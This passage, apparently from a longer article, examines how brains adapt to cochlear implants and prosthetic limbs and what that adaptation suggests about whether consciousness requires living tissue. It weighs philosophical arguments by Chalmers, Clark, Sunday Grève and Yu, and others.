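# Brain plasticity and what neural implants can show about whether consciousness needs living tissue

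## What implants replace, what the brain learns, and the question this raises

A neuroprosthesis, or neural implant, is a device that replaces or bypasses part of the nervous system by electrically stimulating neurons or recording from them. The cochlear implant, which gives deaf people a form of hearing, is the most widely used implant that restores a sense. *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration* (Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic, 2026) reports that more than a million people have received one. Other implants produce sight or touch. Users often make out little on the first day but much more some months later, with largely the same hardware, because the brain learns to use the signals.

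This learning bears on the question of whether consciousness needs living tissue. An implant does electronically a job that cells used to do, in a conscious person who can describe the result. Some philosophers cite working implants as evidence that artificial parts can play a part in conscious experience. Others reply that the learning happens in the tissue, so the tissue is what matters for consciousness.

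### One user's first year

*The Experience of Adult-Onset Hearing Loss and Adaptation to a Cochlear Implant* (Dobkin, 2025) is a neurologist's account of his own case. He lost his hearing gradually over several decades and received an implant in his right ear in 2023.

In a healthy ear, hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral tube of the inner ear, turn vibration into signals in the auditory nerve. High pitches excite the base of the spiral and low pitches excite its far end. An implant bypasses damaged hair cells. According to the NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, a microphone picks up sound, a processor selects and arranges it, a transmitter and receiver convert the result into electric impulses, and an array of electrodes sends these to different regions of the auditory nerve. Dobkin's array has 22 electrodes, with the deepest handling low frequencies and those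 near the base handling high ones, roughly as in a healthy cochlea.

Three weeks after the operation, an audiologist switched the device on. Her voice sounded flat and robotic to him, with a crackle like frying. She read out ten vegetables and he recognized two. He heard "cucumber" as "salamander". After a few more readings he recognized nine, though by then he was choosing among words he had already come across.

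His wife then read him syllables and single words for several hours a day while he kept his other ear plugged. For some weeks, he lost each session's gains by the next day. He moved on to audiobooks, at first at 60% of normal speed with the printed text in front of him. Before the operation, he had recognised barely 10% of single words with his right ear in a soundproof room. One month after activation he recognised 48%, and at four months 64%. For the first five months he heard every speaker as several voices, one from the hearing aid in his left ear, one from the implant and an unmerged mixture of the two. These then fused, and at six months he could recognise his family by voice. His test scores stopped climbing at about eight months, but conversation kept getting easier until about a year and a half after the operation. He has not regained his pleasure in music or his ability to tell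 where a sound is coming from.

His course is fairly typical. Speech heard through a new implant is commonly unintelligible at first and becomes usable within several months to a year, according to *Speech outcomes in cochlear implant users depend on visual cross-modal cortical activity* (2025). In the studies that *Preliminary Evidence to Support a De-Escalated Cochlear Implant Programming Paradigm* (2023) reviews, the largest gains came in the first one to three months.

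The electrodes and implanted receiver stayed the same throughout, but the settings changed. After the first month the audiologist raised the volume at conversational frequencies and made other adjustments, which may explain some of the rise from 48% to 64%. The contact between metal and tissue also changes. Over the first three to six months, the electrical impedance at the electrodes falls and users come to tolerate stronger stimulation, which widens the usable range between soft and loud. *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes* (2026) links that wider range to better speech scores. The device side is therefore roughly constant, and "the device never changed" is a slight overstatement.

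### Where other implants connect

A retinal implant stimulates nerve cells that survive in the retina after the light-sensitive cells die. A visual-cortex implant bypasses the eye and the optic nerve and stimulates the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, where small currents produce spots of light. A nerve implant stimulates the remaining sensory nerves in an amputee's stump, and the user feels touch on the missing hand. A touch-cortex implant stimulates the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of brain that contains a map of the body's surface.

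The percept is what the user consciously experiences when the implant is active, such as a tone, a spot of light or a touch. The biological remainder is the living nervous system that remains behind the device. With a cochlear implant, this is the whole hearing pathway from the auditory nerve upward. With a visual-cortex implant, it is smaller but still includes the cortex.

### What changes in the brain, and how fast

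Plasticity is a lasting change in how neurons respond or connect, caused by experience, injury or altered input. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) defines it in a way that suits implants well, as a quantitative change in a neuron, circuit or region that makes the same input produce a new output. Adaptation is the resulting change in what an implant user perceives. Plasticity takes several forms, which occur over very different timescales.

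At the smallest scale, synapses, the junctions between neurons, grow stronger or weaker. In long-term potentiation, a brief burst of high-frequency stimulation strengthens a synapse for a long time; long-term depression is a lasting weakening. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) distinguishes an early phase of potentiation, which lasts one to two hours and relies on temporary changes to proteins already in the cell, from a late phase, which requires the cell to make new protein and can last as long as a long-term memory. In *Pursuing Synaptic Plasticity From Cortex to LTP in the Hippocampus*, Bliss (2024) recalls that he and Tony Gardner-Medwin produced potentiation that lasted for days in awake rabbits, which they reported in 1973.

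Unmasking appears sooner. Many connections in the cortex have little effect because inhibitory neurons suppress them. When the usual input stops, the inhibition drops and these latent connections start to drive their targets. Statsenko, Kuznetsov and Ljubisaljevich (2025), in *Hallmarks of Brain Plasticity*, report that this happens within minutes of an injury, with further remodelling over the following months.

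The slower remodelling shows up in cortical maps, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring fingers or pitches. Merzenich and colleagues cut the nerve that serves much of the palm in adult monkeys and recorded from the patch of cortex that had lost its input. Much of the patch immediately responded to touch on the back of the hand. These responses were broad and disorderly at first, but sharpened into a regular layout over weeks and months. In the auditory cortex of animals, maps can begin to change within hours to days.

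Researchers dispute how much such maps change. Makin and Krakauer interpret the monkey results as the unmasking and tuning of existing connections, and they deny that tissue ever acquires a new function in the way that words like "takeover" suggest. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards, and found the cortical maps of the hand and lips largely unchanged (*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, 2025).

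Perceptual learning is improvement at a specific sensory task through practice, and it is the form that Dobkin's hours with audiobooks most resemble. It builds up gradually and can last for years. In *Feature-based attention enables robust, long-lasting location transfer in human perceptual learning* (2021), people who had trained to tell apart the orientations of visual patterns kept their gains for more than a year. The improvement is usually specific to the trained stimulus, which *Learning by Exposure in the Visual System* (2022) treats as one of the main characteristics of perceptual learning. It can also occur with little change in the sensory map. Makin and Krakauer cite a study of monkeys in which altered tuning in the primary visual cortex explained less than a tenth of the animals' improvement. They also cite later work that attributes the improvement to higher areas getting better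 at reading out what the sensory cortex already contains.

Some improvements involve no plasticity. When Dobkin misheard a word several times, his wife showed him the word in print and said it again, and he heard it correctly at once. His knowledge of English let him do this without any synapse having to change first.

### Causing an experience and carrying it

A substrate is the material, together with its physical processes, in which a mental function occurs. Neurons are one substrate, and silicon circuits may be another. The substrate question is whether consciousness depends on the material or only on how the parts work together. Mogensen (2025) discusses both answers in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. The first is that any material will do if its parts interact and turn inputs into outputs in the right pattern. The second is that consciousness is specifically an activity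 of nervous tissue, much as water is H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid.

An artificial part can affect experience, as a lamp does, without showing whether consciousness needs living tissue. When someone looks at a red cup, the lamp, the cup, the lens of the eye and the retina all help cause the seeing. Presumably, some activity further along the causal chain is the physical process that makes up the experience, or a piece of that process. A part carries conscious function if it belongs to that process, but not if it only sets the process going.

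The retina almost certainly helps cause visual experience without being a necessary part of it. People who lose both eyes as adults can still dream in pictures, and electrical current in the visual cortex makes people see spots of light without involving the retina. Similarly, all three people whom Schone and colleagues followed felt a vivid phantom hand after amputation, so the hand's skin and nerve endings cannot be a necessary part of the experience of feeling a hand.

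The visual cortex is a better candidate for carrying vision. People with healthy eyes but extensive damage to the visual cortex report that they see nothing. This alone proves little, because cutting both optic nerves also causes blindness. But visual experience can continue without eyes or optic nerves, and there is little sign that it continues without the visual cortex. Researchers still dispute which cortical areas carry it, and whether the primary visual cortex is one of them.

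A cochlear implant does the work of hair cells, which come at the start of the hearing pathway, as the retina does for sight. A visual-cortex implant is in the right part of the brain to test whether consciousness needs living tissue, but it doesn't replace the neurons there. Its electrodes pass current into those neurons, which still do the firing.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The best-known argument that consciousness does not depend on the brain's material is the philosopher David Chalmers's gradual replacement thought experiment. A conscious person's neurons are replaced one by one with functionally equivalent silicon parts, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, until no living tissue remains and the person still behaves and talks exactly as before. If the final silicon system has no experience, then experience either stopped abruptly at a single replacement or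 faded gradually. An abrupt stop would be an arbitrary break unlike anything else in the laws of nature, while gradual fading would mean that the person went on sincerely reporting bright colours and loud sounds with no way of noticing the loss. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon system is conscious.

Mogensen and other philosophers have objected to the argument at several points. Even if it succeeds, it shows only what would follow if someone made such parts, not whether anyone could. Working implants attract attention because they look like crude early versions of those parts. But Dobkin's brain had to learn a great deal, whereas in the thought experiment the rest of the brain has nothing to learn, because every new part matches the old one exactly.

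### The confound

A confound is a second factor that changes along with the one under study and could explain the result by itself. Suppose a runner buys new shoes the same week she joins a running club, and two months later she is faster. The shoes, the training, or both may have made her faster, and we can't tell which from her times alone.

Implants raise the same difficulty. Dobkin recognised a tenth of words before his operation and nearly two thirds four months after activation. He could not have done this without an implant, but his brain also changed over those months, and the before-and-after scores do not separate the two effects. Switching the implant off does not separate them either. Hearing stops, but seeing also stops when people close their eyes, and nobody concludes from this that eyelids or retinas carry visual experience. Mo and colleagues tested 19 new users repeatedly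 over a year without a control group, so familiarity with the tasks could also account for some of the improvement they measured.

Audiologists already face a practical version of this problem. A new user who spends some months with setting A and then tries setting B will tend to favour A, regardless of which is better, because the brain has adapted to it. Lambriks, van Hoof and colleagues (2023), in *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants*, avoided this by giving 14 new users two processors with different settings. A random schedule determined which one they wore each day for three months from the first fitting, so they didn't adapt to one setting before trying the other. This method can't be used to compare the device's contribution with that of the brain's learning, because users can't alternate between the two.

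There are three positions on what adaptation means for the substrate question. The first is that it supports the artificial-parts claim, because if a brain can learn to hear or see with an electronic part, then what matters is how the part works with the rest of the brain, not what it is made of. The second is that it undercuts the claim, because the percept improves while the device stays much the same, which suggests that living tissue is essential and the device only supplies it with input. The third is that it leaves the matter open, because a brain would have to learn an unfamiliar signal whether or not silicon can carry conscious function.

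## The case that working implants show artificial parts sharing in conscious function

Sunday Grève and Yu (2023), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, argue that prosthetic limbs already make up a small part of some people's consciousness, and that replacing more of a person with artificial parts could eventually produce a conscious machine. They count something as a machine if its makers used methods that are not mainly biological, which includes a limb of metal and silicon but excludes nerve tissue regrown from stem cells. Since nobody knows how to build consciousness from scratch, they start with conscious people and consider what happens as artificial parts replace biological ones.

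### The argument from prosthetic limbs

Their example is an artificial limb with connections to the nervous system in both directions. Outgoing signals move the limb and incoming ones give the user some feeling in it, including a sense of where it is. The argument has three premises:

1. The human nervous system, including the brain and spinal cord, constitutes human consciousness. Whatever happens in the mind, some activity in the nervous system underlies it.
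2. People's conscious states normally include sensations from their limbs, because the nervous system extends into the limbs.
3. Some amputees' conscious states include sensations from a prosthetic limb, because engineers have artificially restored the relevant parts of their nervous systems.

Sunday Grève and Yu conclude that these amputees' nervous systems now extend into the prosthesis, so the prosthesis partly constitutes their consciousness. On their view, it performs some conscious function rather than merely causing the experience.

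The first premise combines two claims. The first is that every experience depends on some nervous activity, which most scientists would accept. The second, that every part of the nervous system helps to make up experience, is much stronger, and the conclusion depends on something close to it. A circuit in the spinal cord jerks a hand back from a hot stove before the person feels any pain, and it isn't obvious that this part of the nervous system helps to make up the pain.

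### Thesea

A prosthetic limb leaves almost all of the living nervous system in place, so Sunday Grève and Yu extend the argument with a story. A century from now, a young woman named Thesea develops a disease that slowly destroys her nervous system. Her name recalls the ship of Theseus, whose keepers replaced it plank by plank. Surgeons can replace each part of her nervous system with an implant as it fails. The operations are far enough apart that therapy and "her system's continued neuroplasticity" allow her to integrate each implant before she needs the next.

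People will disagree about when Thesea stops being a human and becomes a machine. Some would call her a machine only once implants had replaced her brain and spinal cord, or even her whole body. Sunday Grève and Yu think the principle is the same whichever point we choose. In their view, anyone who accepts that silicon can restore one part of a nervous system should accept that Thesea could become a machine and remain conscious.

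Chalmers's gradual replacement argument requires parts that match the originals exactly. Thesea's implants could start out as crude as Dobkin's, as long as her nervous system learned to use them. Her story relies on plasticity instead of perfect copying, which makes it much closer to what surgeons do now.

It also creates a difficulty that Chalmers doesn't face. Each operation removes some of the tissue that would have to learn to use the next implant, and by the last one hardly any is left. Well before then, the implants would have to adapt to one another. Sunday Grève and Yu mention research on memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, which makes them a little like synapses. Future implants may learn as well as tissue does, but the fact that living brains adapt to implants is no evidence for that.

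### Why learning might count in the device's favour

People who hold this view think a foreign object becomes part of someone through adaptation. They would say that by the time Dobkin could recognise his family by voice, his brain had come to treat the implant much as it would treat an ear.

The philosopher Andy Clark has defended a broader version of the idea for decades. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, Clark (2000) says that he has no implants and doesn't even wear glasses, but is still becoming a cyborg. He argues that humans have "unusually plastic brains" that have always worked by using things outside the body, such as pen and paper. In his view, these things become proper parts of the system that thinks.

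*Reinventing Ourselves* considers the objection that a skilled tool user is just "the same old user in command of a new tool", and answers it with recordings from monkeys' brains. Some neurons in the parietal cortex respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. Researchers recorded from such neurons while macaques learned to pull in food with a rake. After five minutes of raking, some of the neurons responded to things seen anywhere along the rake, as if it had become part of the arm. Merely holding the rake had no such effect.

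A second experiment, by Carmena and colleagues in 2003, used an actual brain implant. They placed 320 electrodes in the frontal and parietal lobes of a monkey that was learning to move a cursor with a joystick, and trained a computer to match patterns of neural activity to movements. They then disconnected the joystick, and the monkey learned to move the cursor with its brain activity alone. Finally, they routed the commands through a robot arm, so that the arm's movements drove the cursor. The monkey's performance dropped sharply, partly because the arm added a delay of 60 to 90 milliseconds, and took two days to recover. Meanwhile, the response patterns of its neurons changed, which the experimenters interpreted as the brain absorbing the dynamics of the arm.

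Clark uses these results to distinguish incorporating a tool from merely using one. He imagines creatures that always work out what a tool can do from its length and shape, perhaps so fast that they handle a rake as well as any human expert. He thinks they would still only be using the rake, because their brains would not have recalibrated around it. On his view, there would be less reason to count a device that required no learning as part of its user.

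He also points out that people have to learn to use their own bodies. Infants move more or less at random until they discover which commands move which parts, and the brain has to keep adjusting as the limbs grow. I think this is the best argument for counting adaptation in an implant's favour.

A person's brain has to learn to use their own arms, so the need to learn to use an artificial part does not show that the part cannot belong to them.

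But this kind of belonging shows little about whether an object shares in conscious function. Nobody thinks a rake becomes part of what makes up a monkey's experience after five minutes of raking. The raking changes the monkey's body schema, which Clark defines as a set of unconscious neural settings for what the body can do and reach. Those settings represent the rake, but they are in the brain.

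Clark (2009) draws a similar line in *Spreading the Joy?*, which discusses devices that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on a blind person's back or tongue. At first users feel only the touches. After practice moving the camera themselves, they report something more like vision, and they duck when a ball comes at their heads. The philosopher Alva Noë takes this as evidence that experience depends on the whole loop through body and world, not on the brain alone. Clark replies that the loop may only have trained the neurons, whose activity is then enough for the experience. The same reply applies to a cochlear implant. Months of learning with the device show that it helped to shape the brain, but the brain could still be doing all of the experiencing.

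### Part of the nervous system, or an input to it?

The third premise of the prosthetic limb argument depends on what "restored" means. An amputee who feels touch again has certainly regained a function, but the argument also requires the prosthesis to have become part of the nervous system. Glasses restore clear sight without becoming part of it. Bamford (2012), an engineer of neural implants, writes in *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate* that existing implants typically act as an input to the nervous system or an output from it. A sensing hand does both, taking commands from the body and sending touch signals back. Bekkers and Ciaunica instead see these limbs as a sign that the living tissue does the essential work.

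Sunday Grève and Yu could reply that nerve endings in the skin are also inputs, and everyone counts them as part of the nervous system. If a sensor does the same job, excluding it because it isn't made of cells assumes what is in dispute. The reply is fair, but it gives the prosthesis only the status of the nerve endings it replaced. Those seem to cause experience rather than form part of it, because amputees go on feeling a hand after its nerve endings are gone. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Clark quotes, adds that damage to the brain areas that represent a body part does abolish the experience of it. So even if a prosthetic hand is fully part of the nervous system, it probably belongs to a portion that has no conscious function.

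### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa raise a more general objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They target the extended mind thesis, which Clark and Chalmers proposed in 1998. One of its main examples is Otto, a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook's contents can count among Otto's beliefs. Adams and Aizawa mock this reasoning with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

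Adams and Aizawa argue that one thing can interact with another, however closely, without being part of it. Motor neurons drive muscles but are not part of them, and the release of a chemical signal where they meet is not part of the muscle's contraction. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that one thing is part of another because the two are connected. They say that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on its own nature. They propose that such a process must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of words and warning lights, doesn't come from convention. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

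Clark replied in the same volume with a riddle of his own: Why did the V4 neuron think there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron in V4, an area of the visual cortex, thinks anything, but it can still be part of the monkey's thinking. Clark says that coupling is likewise supposed to make a notebook or a pencil part of a larger system that thinks, without the object itself thinking. Only certain kinds of coupling will do this. The resource has to be reliably available, easy to access and more or less automatically trusted. A cochlear implant worn all day meets those conditions better than a notebook does.

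*Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a post on the blog *The Bounds of Cognition*, accepts that coupling may show what belongs to a system, but argues that it doesn't show whether the system has acquired a cognitive process or just a tool. The bones of the middle ear, for example, are living tissue, always available and thoroughly integrated into hearing, but no one thinks they carry the experience of sound. An implant could be just as much a part of its user and still not carry any experience.

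None of this implies that silicon is the wrong material. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended cognition is logically possible. In *Where is my mind?*, a letter to the London Review of Books, Clark describes a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit. According to Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Adams and Aizawa agree that the circuit would be part of her thinking. It does some of the dividing, whereas a prosthetic hand only supplies signals for the brain to work on.

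Clark doesn't think, though, that his arguments about thinking carry over to consciousness. In *Spreading the Joy?* he compares the outside world to a television transmitter, which controls the picture from moment to moment but isn't part of the machinery in the set that produces it. He suggests that conscious experience may require neurons to coordinate within milliseconds, which is too fast for signals that have to pass through muscles and limbs. He adds in a footnote that a fast enough brain-machine interface might expand the physical basis of consciousness. In *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, Vold argues that foreseeable technology could overcome the limits on speed and bandwidth that this objection relies on.

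Chalmers, who had suggested the bandwidth explanation, now thinks Vold is probably right, since vision takes in enormous amounts of information very quickly. He proposes instead that consciousness requires information to be directly available for controlling thought and action. Information reaching the eye is only indirectly available, because it must first travel to the visual cortex and onward. The same is largely true of information reaching a cochlear implant or a sensing hand. But Chalmers sees no obstacle to consciousness extending into a circuit that replaced the brain processes underlying an experience.

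### From the limb to the brain

Sunday Grève and Yu don't claim that prosthetic limbs settle whether a machine could be conscious. An amputee still has a living brain, and they concede it may turn out that "some human part is ultimately necessary". They add that this may seem especially plausible because the limbs connect only to the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. They answer that the central and peripheral parts are both nerve activity at a certain level of abstraction. On their view, if engineers can replace some of it, it becomes hard to deny that they could in theory replace any of it.

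This assumes that the chosen level of abstraction is the one that matters for consciousness. The retina and the visual cortex both consist of active nerve cells, yet people can still have visual experiences after losing the retina, but apparently not after losing the visual cortex. Describing both simply as nerve activity leaves out whatever explains that difference.

The phrase "nerve activity" is also ambiguous. If it means the activity of living nerve cells, then silicon doesn't have any, and the similarity between limb nerves and the brain is no reason to think silicon could replace either. If it means a pattern of signalling that other materials could produce, then silicon may well have it, but the argument then assumes that consciousness depends on the pattern and not the material, which is what it was supposed to help establish.

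There are practical differences too. Bamford points out that connections within the brain are far denser than those at its edge, so replacing it piece by piece would at some stage require a huge number of links between tissue and electronics. The brain also stores what a person has learned, and it is unclear how anyone would transfer that to a new part. With therapy and plasticity, Thesea might learn to use a replacement for part of her memory system, but this would not restore the memories the old part held.

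Sunday Grève and Yu ask anyone who doubts the story to say where the replacement would go wrong. Until someone finds a point beyond which no further progress is possible, they think it reasonable to believe that Thesea could stay conscious throughout. But if consciousness needs living tissue, every operation might succeed by any measure her surgeons have, and Thesea might still go on describing sights and sounds that she no longer experienced. Chalmers's argument is meant to rule that out. Without it, or something like it, Thesea's story doesn't show that a working nervous system would be a conscious one.

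## The case that adaptation shows living tissue doing the essential work

Dobkin at one point recognised two vegetables out of ten with his implant, and months later he could tell his family apart by voice. The implant had the same 22 electrodes throughout, so the improvement came from his brain. People who think consciousness depends on living tissue find this the most telling fact about implants.

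### The argument from difference

Suppose an implant user listens to a recording on the first day and again at six months, and hears it better the second time. The electrodes and the sound are the same on both occasions, so the improvement must come from something else that changed in between, and the main thing that changed is the brain.

Early changes in the device's settings and its contact with the tissue may have improved Dobkin's word scores, but they probably don't explain why the several versions he heard of each voice fused into one.

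The argument explains the improvement well, but its result depends on which two days we compare. If we compare the day before activation with the day of activation, the brain is practically the same on both, but the device has been switched on, and the user hears a voice, however flat and robotic, where there was next to nothing before. By the same reasoning, we would credit that change to the device.

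Another gap is that the part that changed need not be the part where the result takes place. A violin student who sounds dreadful in September may sound passable by June on the same violin. All the learning happened in the student, but the strings and the wooden body still make the sound.

### What the brain can do with the device off

A better argument, the argument from sufficiency, starts from experiences that occur while the device is inactive. If the living tissue can produce a type of percept on its own, then the device can't be a necessary part of what makes up percepts of that type.

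Someone who went deaf as an adult can imagine a familiar tune or dream of a voice with their cochlear implant's processor off. Tinnitus, a ringing or hissing with no outside source, is common among people who get these implants, and taking the processor off at night doesn't end it. All three people Schone and colleagues followed still felt their hand after losing it.

Artificial limbs linked to the nervous system let us compare what goes in with what the user feels. *The rubber hand illusion is a fallible method to study ownership* reports on four people who had lost an arm above the elbow and had electrodes on the severed nerves. They felt a burst of current as a gentle touch or tap on the phantom hand, which seemed to occupy the same space as the prosthetic one, but the current entered the nerve much higher up the arm.

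*Proprioception* (Marasco and de Nooij, 2022) describes a more striking case, involving people who had undergone targeted reinnervation. In this technique, surgeons redirect the nerves of a lost hand into other muscles and patches of skin. When experimenters vibrated the reinnervated muscles, people felt the missing hand close in a coordinated grip, such as a fine pinch or a grasp around a cylinder. All the participants reported similar movements. The vibration only shook the muscle and didn't specify how the fingers should move together, so the nervous system supplied that coordination.

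Phantom hands are a reason to doubt Sunday Grève and Yu's claim that a prosthesis partly constitutes its user's consciousness, because they suggest that the brain can produce the experience of a hand without a hand or a prosthesis. They don't refute the claim, because a prosthesis could still partly constitute the experience when it is in use, even if the brain can produce that experience alone.

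Dreams and tinnitus also fall short of perception. Dobkin's brain might produce his wife's voice in a dream, but it can't produce the word she is saying now unless something brings in the sound. People who favour the tissue view can accept this, and would compare the implant to Clark's television transmitter, which controls the picture without being part of the set.

Living parts fail the same test, including hair cells and the retina. The argument distinguishes parts by their place in the pathway, so a silicon ear and a living ear get the same result. It doesn't show whether silicon could do the work of the parts further in.

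### Bekkers and Ciaunica on artificial limbs

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, claim that being alive is what matters for consciousness. Their main subject is AI, and they argue that it would be permissible to switch off a machine that begged to stay on. They base this on a view they call Biological Idealism, which treats conscious experience as fundamental and physical things as the way it appears from outside. On this view, an individual subject always appears as a living body, because only a living body actively keeps itself separate from its surroundings.

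Their criterion for life is autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system consists of processes that turn raw matter into the components that carry out those processes, and so maintain the system's boundary. A cell does this, unlike a robot that maintains itself with factory-made parts.

In an appendix, Bekkers and Ciaunica apply the view to Chalmers's gradual replacement argument. They accept that silicon chips might copy everything neurons do for one another, but they think each replacement would remove a little of the person's experience. The person might go through increasing depersonalization, in which thoughts feel mechanical or foreign, until only a talking automaton with no experience was left.

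Nobody has replaced anyone's neurons like this, so they turn to artificial limbs, which they call a "mild empirical analogue". They cite an estimate that 90–98% of amputees have a vivid phantom limb, which can last for decades. In interviews they cite, users of prostheses described an initial unnaturalness, and one compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". They note that amputees can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, but only if someone strokes or taps it in time with touches the amputee feels. They also say that the best results with advanced prostheses have required surgeons to reinnervate living tissue, and that computation alone has not been enough.

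Phantom limbs show that the brain's model of the body can still include an arm after the arm is lost. A silicon brain with the same stored model would presumably go on representing the arm too, so phantom limbs don't show whether the model has to be made of living tissue.

The feeling of foreignness has a more ordinary explanation, which is that conventional prostheses have no sense of touch. A living arm can also feel like a dead thing when it goes numb after someone sleeps on it. The interviews that Bekkers and Ciaunica cite also include people who feel the prosthesis as part of their body, and the four people with nerve electrodes reported strong ownership of their prostheses in daily life.

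Those same four people are a problem for the rubber hand evidence. The researchers tried to produce the illusion by stimulating a nerve while a robot tapped the prosthesis where the person felt the touch. This didn't work, even though the participants already thought of the limb as their own. The researchers also tested 30 people with both arms intact, and a third of them never felt the illusion, whether the experimenters stroked the rubber hand or tapped it. Because the test can miss ownership in people who have it, it is weak evidence about what ownership depends on. Matching may still matter in everyday use. In *Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms*, two people took home arms with a sense of touch, and afterwards felt ownership only when the touch they felt properly matched the touch on the prosthesis. But someone who thinks the pattern matters,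 and the material doesn't, would also expect ownership to require well-matched signals.

### What the Marasco study found

Of these observations, only the claim about surgery directly compares living tissue with computation. Bekkers and Ciaunica support it with a 2021 study by Paul Marasco and colleagues.

Cleveland Clinic's *Bionic Arm's Neurorobotic Sensory-Motor Fusion Restores Natural Behaviors* (2021) describes tests with two people with arm amputations who had already had targeted reinnervation. When they tried to move the missing hand, the reinnervated muscles contracted, and a computer turned the muscle signals into movements of the prosthesis. Small robots pressed on the reinnervated skin, which the participants felt as touch on the missing hand. Other robots vibrated the muscles to give a feeling of the hand opening and closing. The team compared the two participants with people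 who had both arms and with users of ordinary prostheses. They also compared the three functions (motor control, touch and the sense of hand movement) working together with each one working separately.

With the full system on, the participants no longer had to watch the hand. When sorting objects by hardness, they balanced speed and accuracy much as people with natural hands do, and they looked ahead to where the next object would go. With it off, they performed like typical users of ordinary prostheses. Marasco and de Nooij say the improvements "occurred without learning". The nerves had to grow into their new sites beforehand, so this means only that participants needed no further practice to use the feedback once it was there.

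This is an odd study to cite for the view that tissue does the essential work. It varied the device while holding the brain and the reinnervated tissue constant, and the device made the difference. Because both participants had had the surgery, the comparison can't show how much the surgery contributed. It surely contributed a lot, since without it a robot pressing on the skin would just feel like pressure on that skin. But Marasco and de Nooij describe the redirected nerves and their target muscles as "biological amplifiers" for faint motor signals. Even if the tissue is indispensable as an amplifier, that doesn't show whether some other amplifier would work.

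Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that reinnervation produces more natural patterns of brain activation. In *A conversation with Dr. Paul Marasco* (Siranosian, 2023), Marasco describes measures of behaviour and reflexes, including how people correct their errors. Brain activity is inferred from these measures.

Behaviour is an uncertain guide to experience here. Marasco and de Nooij report that in earlier work with reinnervated patients, people who received only the sense of hand movement controlled their grip much better, sometimes as well as people with natural hands, but were largely unaware that the feedback was helping. Because a device can greatly improve what someone does without changing much in what they notice, both sides should be careful about treating good performance as a sign that a part has, or lacks, a role in consciousness.

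Bekkers and Ciaunica say it would count against their view if a person's behaviour and self-reports stayed the same after silicon had replaced the neurons wholesale. But by their own account the chips would reproduce the neurons' outputs perfectly, including speech, so the person would never report the depersonalization and would go on saying that everything felt normal even as the experience faded. Their account therefore predicts the same observation that they would treat as a refutation.

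They call their criterion "substrate-neutral" in principle and accept that a self-producing system not based on carbon could be a subject. Silicon's chemistry therefore doesn't rule it out, although present devices are far from meeting the criterion.

### One mental state, different physical bases

Philosophers have argued over plasticity for half a century in a separate debate about whether mental states are simply brain states. A mental state is multiply realizable if different physical bases can produce it. Hilary Putnam brought this idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967. He thought pain was unlikely to be identical to any single type of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a nervous system very unlike a human's.

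In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added plasticity to the case. If one brain region can take over another's function, the same mental state seems to have two physical bases in one brain. They noted that the same is true of everyday objects such as mousetraps, which can have very different mechanisms but are all mousetraps because of what they do. According to the encyclopedia entry *Multiple Realizability*, Ronald Endicott strengthened the point in 1993 with detailed evidence that injury, development and changing demands can shift a function between neural structures.

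The idea that a mental state can move from one patch of tissue to another appeals to people who favour artificial parts, because moving it to silicon then looks like a further step in the same direction.

Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, deny that plasticity shows even the first step. Their demanding standard requires that the mental state be of the same kind before and after the brain changes, and that its two physical bases share no relevant physical feature. Ordinary learning doesn't meet this standard, because when synapses strengthen, what the person knows or perceives also changes. Dobkin's first year doesn't meet it either, because what he heard changed along with his brain.

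Recovery from aphasia looks more promising. Aphasia is a loss of language, and the cases Maimon and Hemmo discuss follow damage to the left side of the brain, usually from a stroke. At first, neither hemisphere shows much activity when the patient attempts a language task. Over about the next six months, areas on the right that mirror the damaged ones become active and some language returns. It looks as if the right hemisphere has learned to do what the left one did.

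Maimon and Hemmo answer that the language network already spanned both hemispheres before the stroke. The left side normally inhibits the right, so they think the change after a stroke involves unmasking and no new mechanism. They add that the right hemisphere is a poor substitute. Later improvement tends to accompany the return of activity on the left, in spared tissue that shows a pattern similar to that of healthy people. Some researchers think that continued dominance by the right side hinders recovery. If a stroke destroys all the language areas of the left temporal lobe, the patient has a severe and lasting deficit. Maimon and Hemmo conclude that any recovery of the old ability happens because the old kind of mechanism has returned.

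Their other main case is Braille. When blind people read it, their primary visual cortex becomes active, though not when they merely sweep a finger over the dots. In sighted people, touch tasks of this kind reduce activity there. But after sighted volunteers wore a blindfold for several days, their visual cortex responded to touch as blind people's does, and the response vanished almost as soon as the blindfold came off. Neurons can't grow new long-range connections and lose them again that fast, so the links between touch and the visual cortex must have been there already.

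Maimon and Hemmo construct a dilemma from this. If Braille readers have the same kind of experience as sighted readers, then the same experience goes with activity in the same area, and there is only one physical basis. If their experience is different, then this isn't multiple realization, because the mental state isn't the same. Worse, two different experiences would then go with the same brain activity, which would break the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical one.

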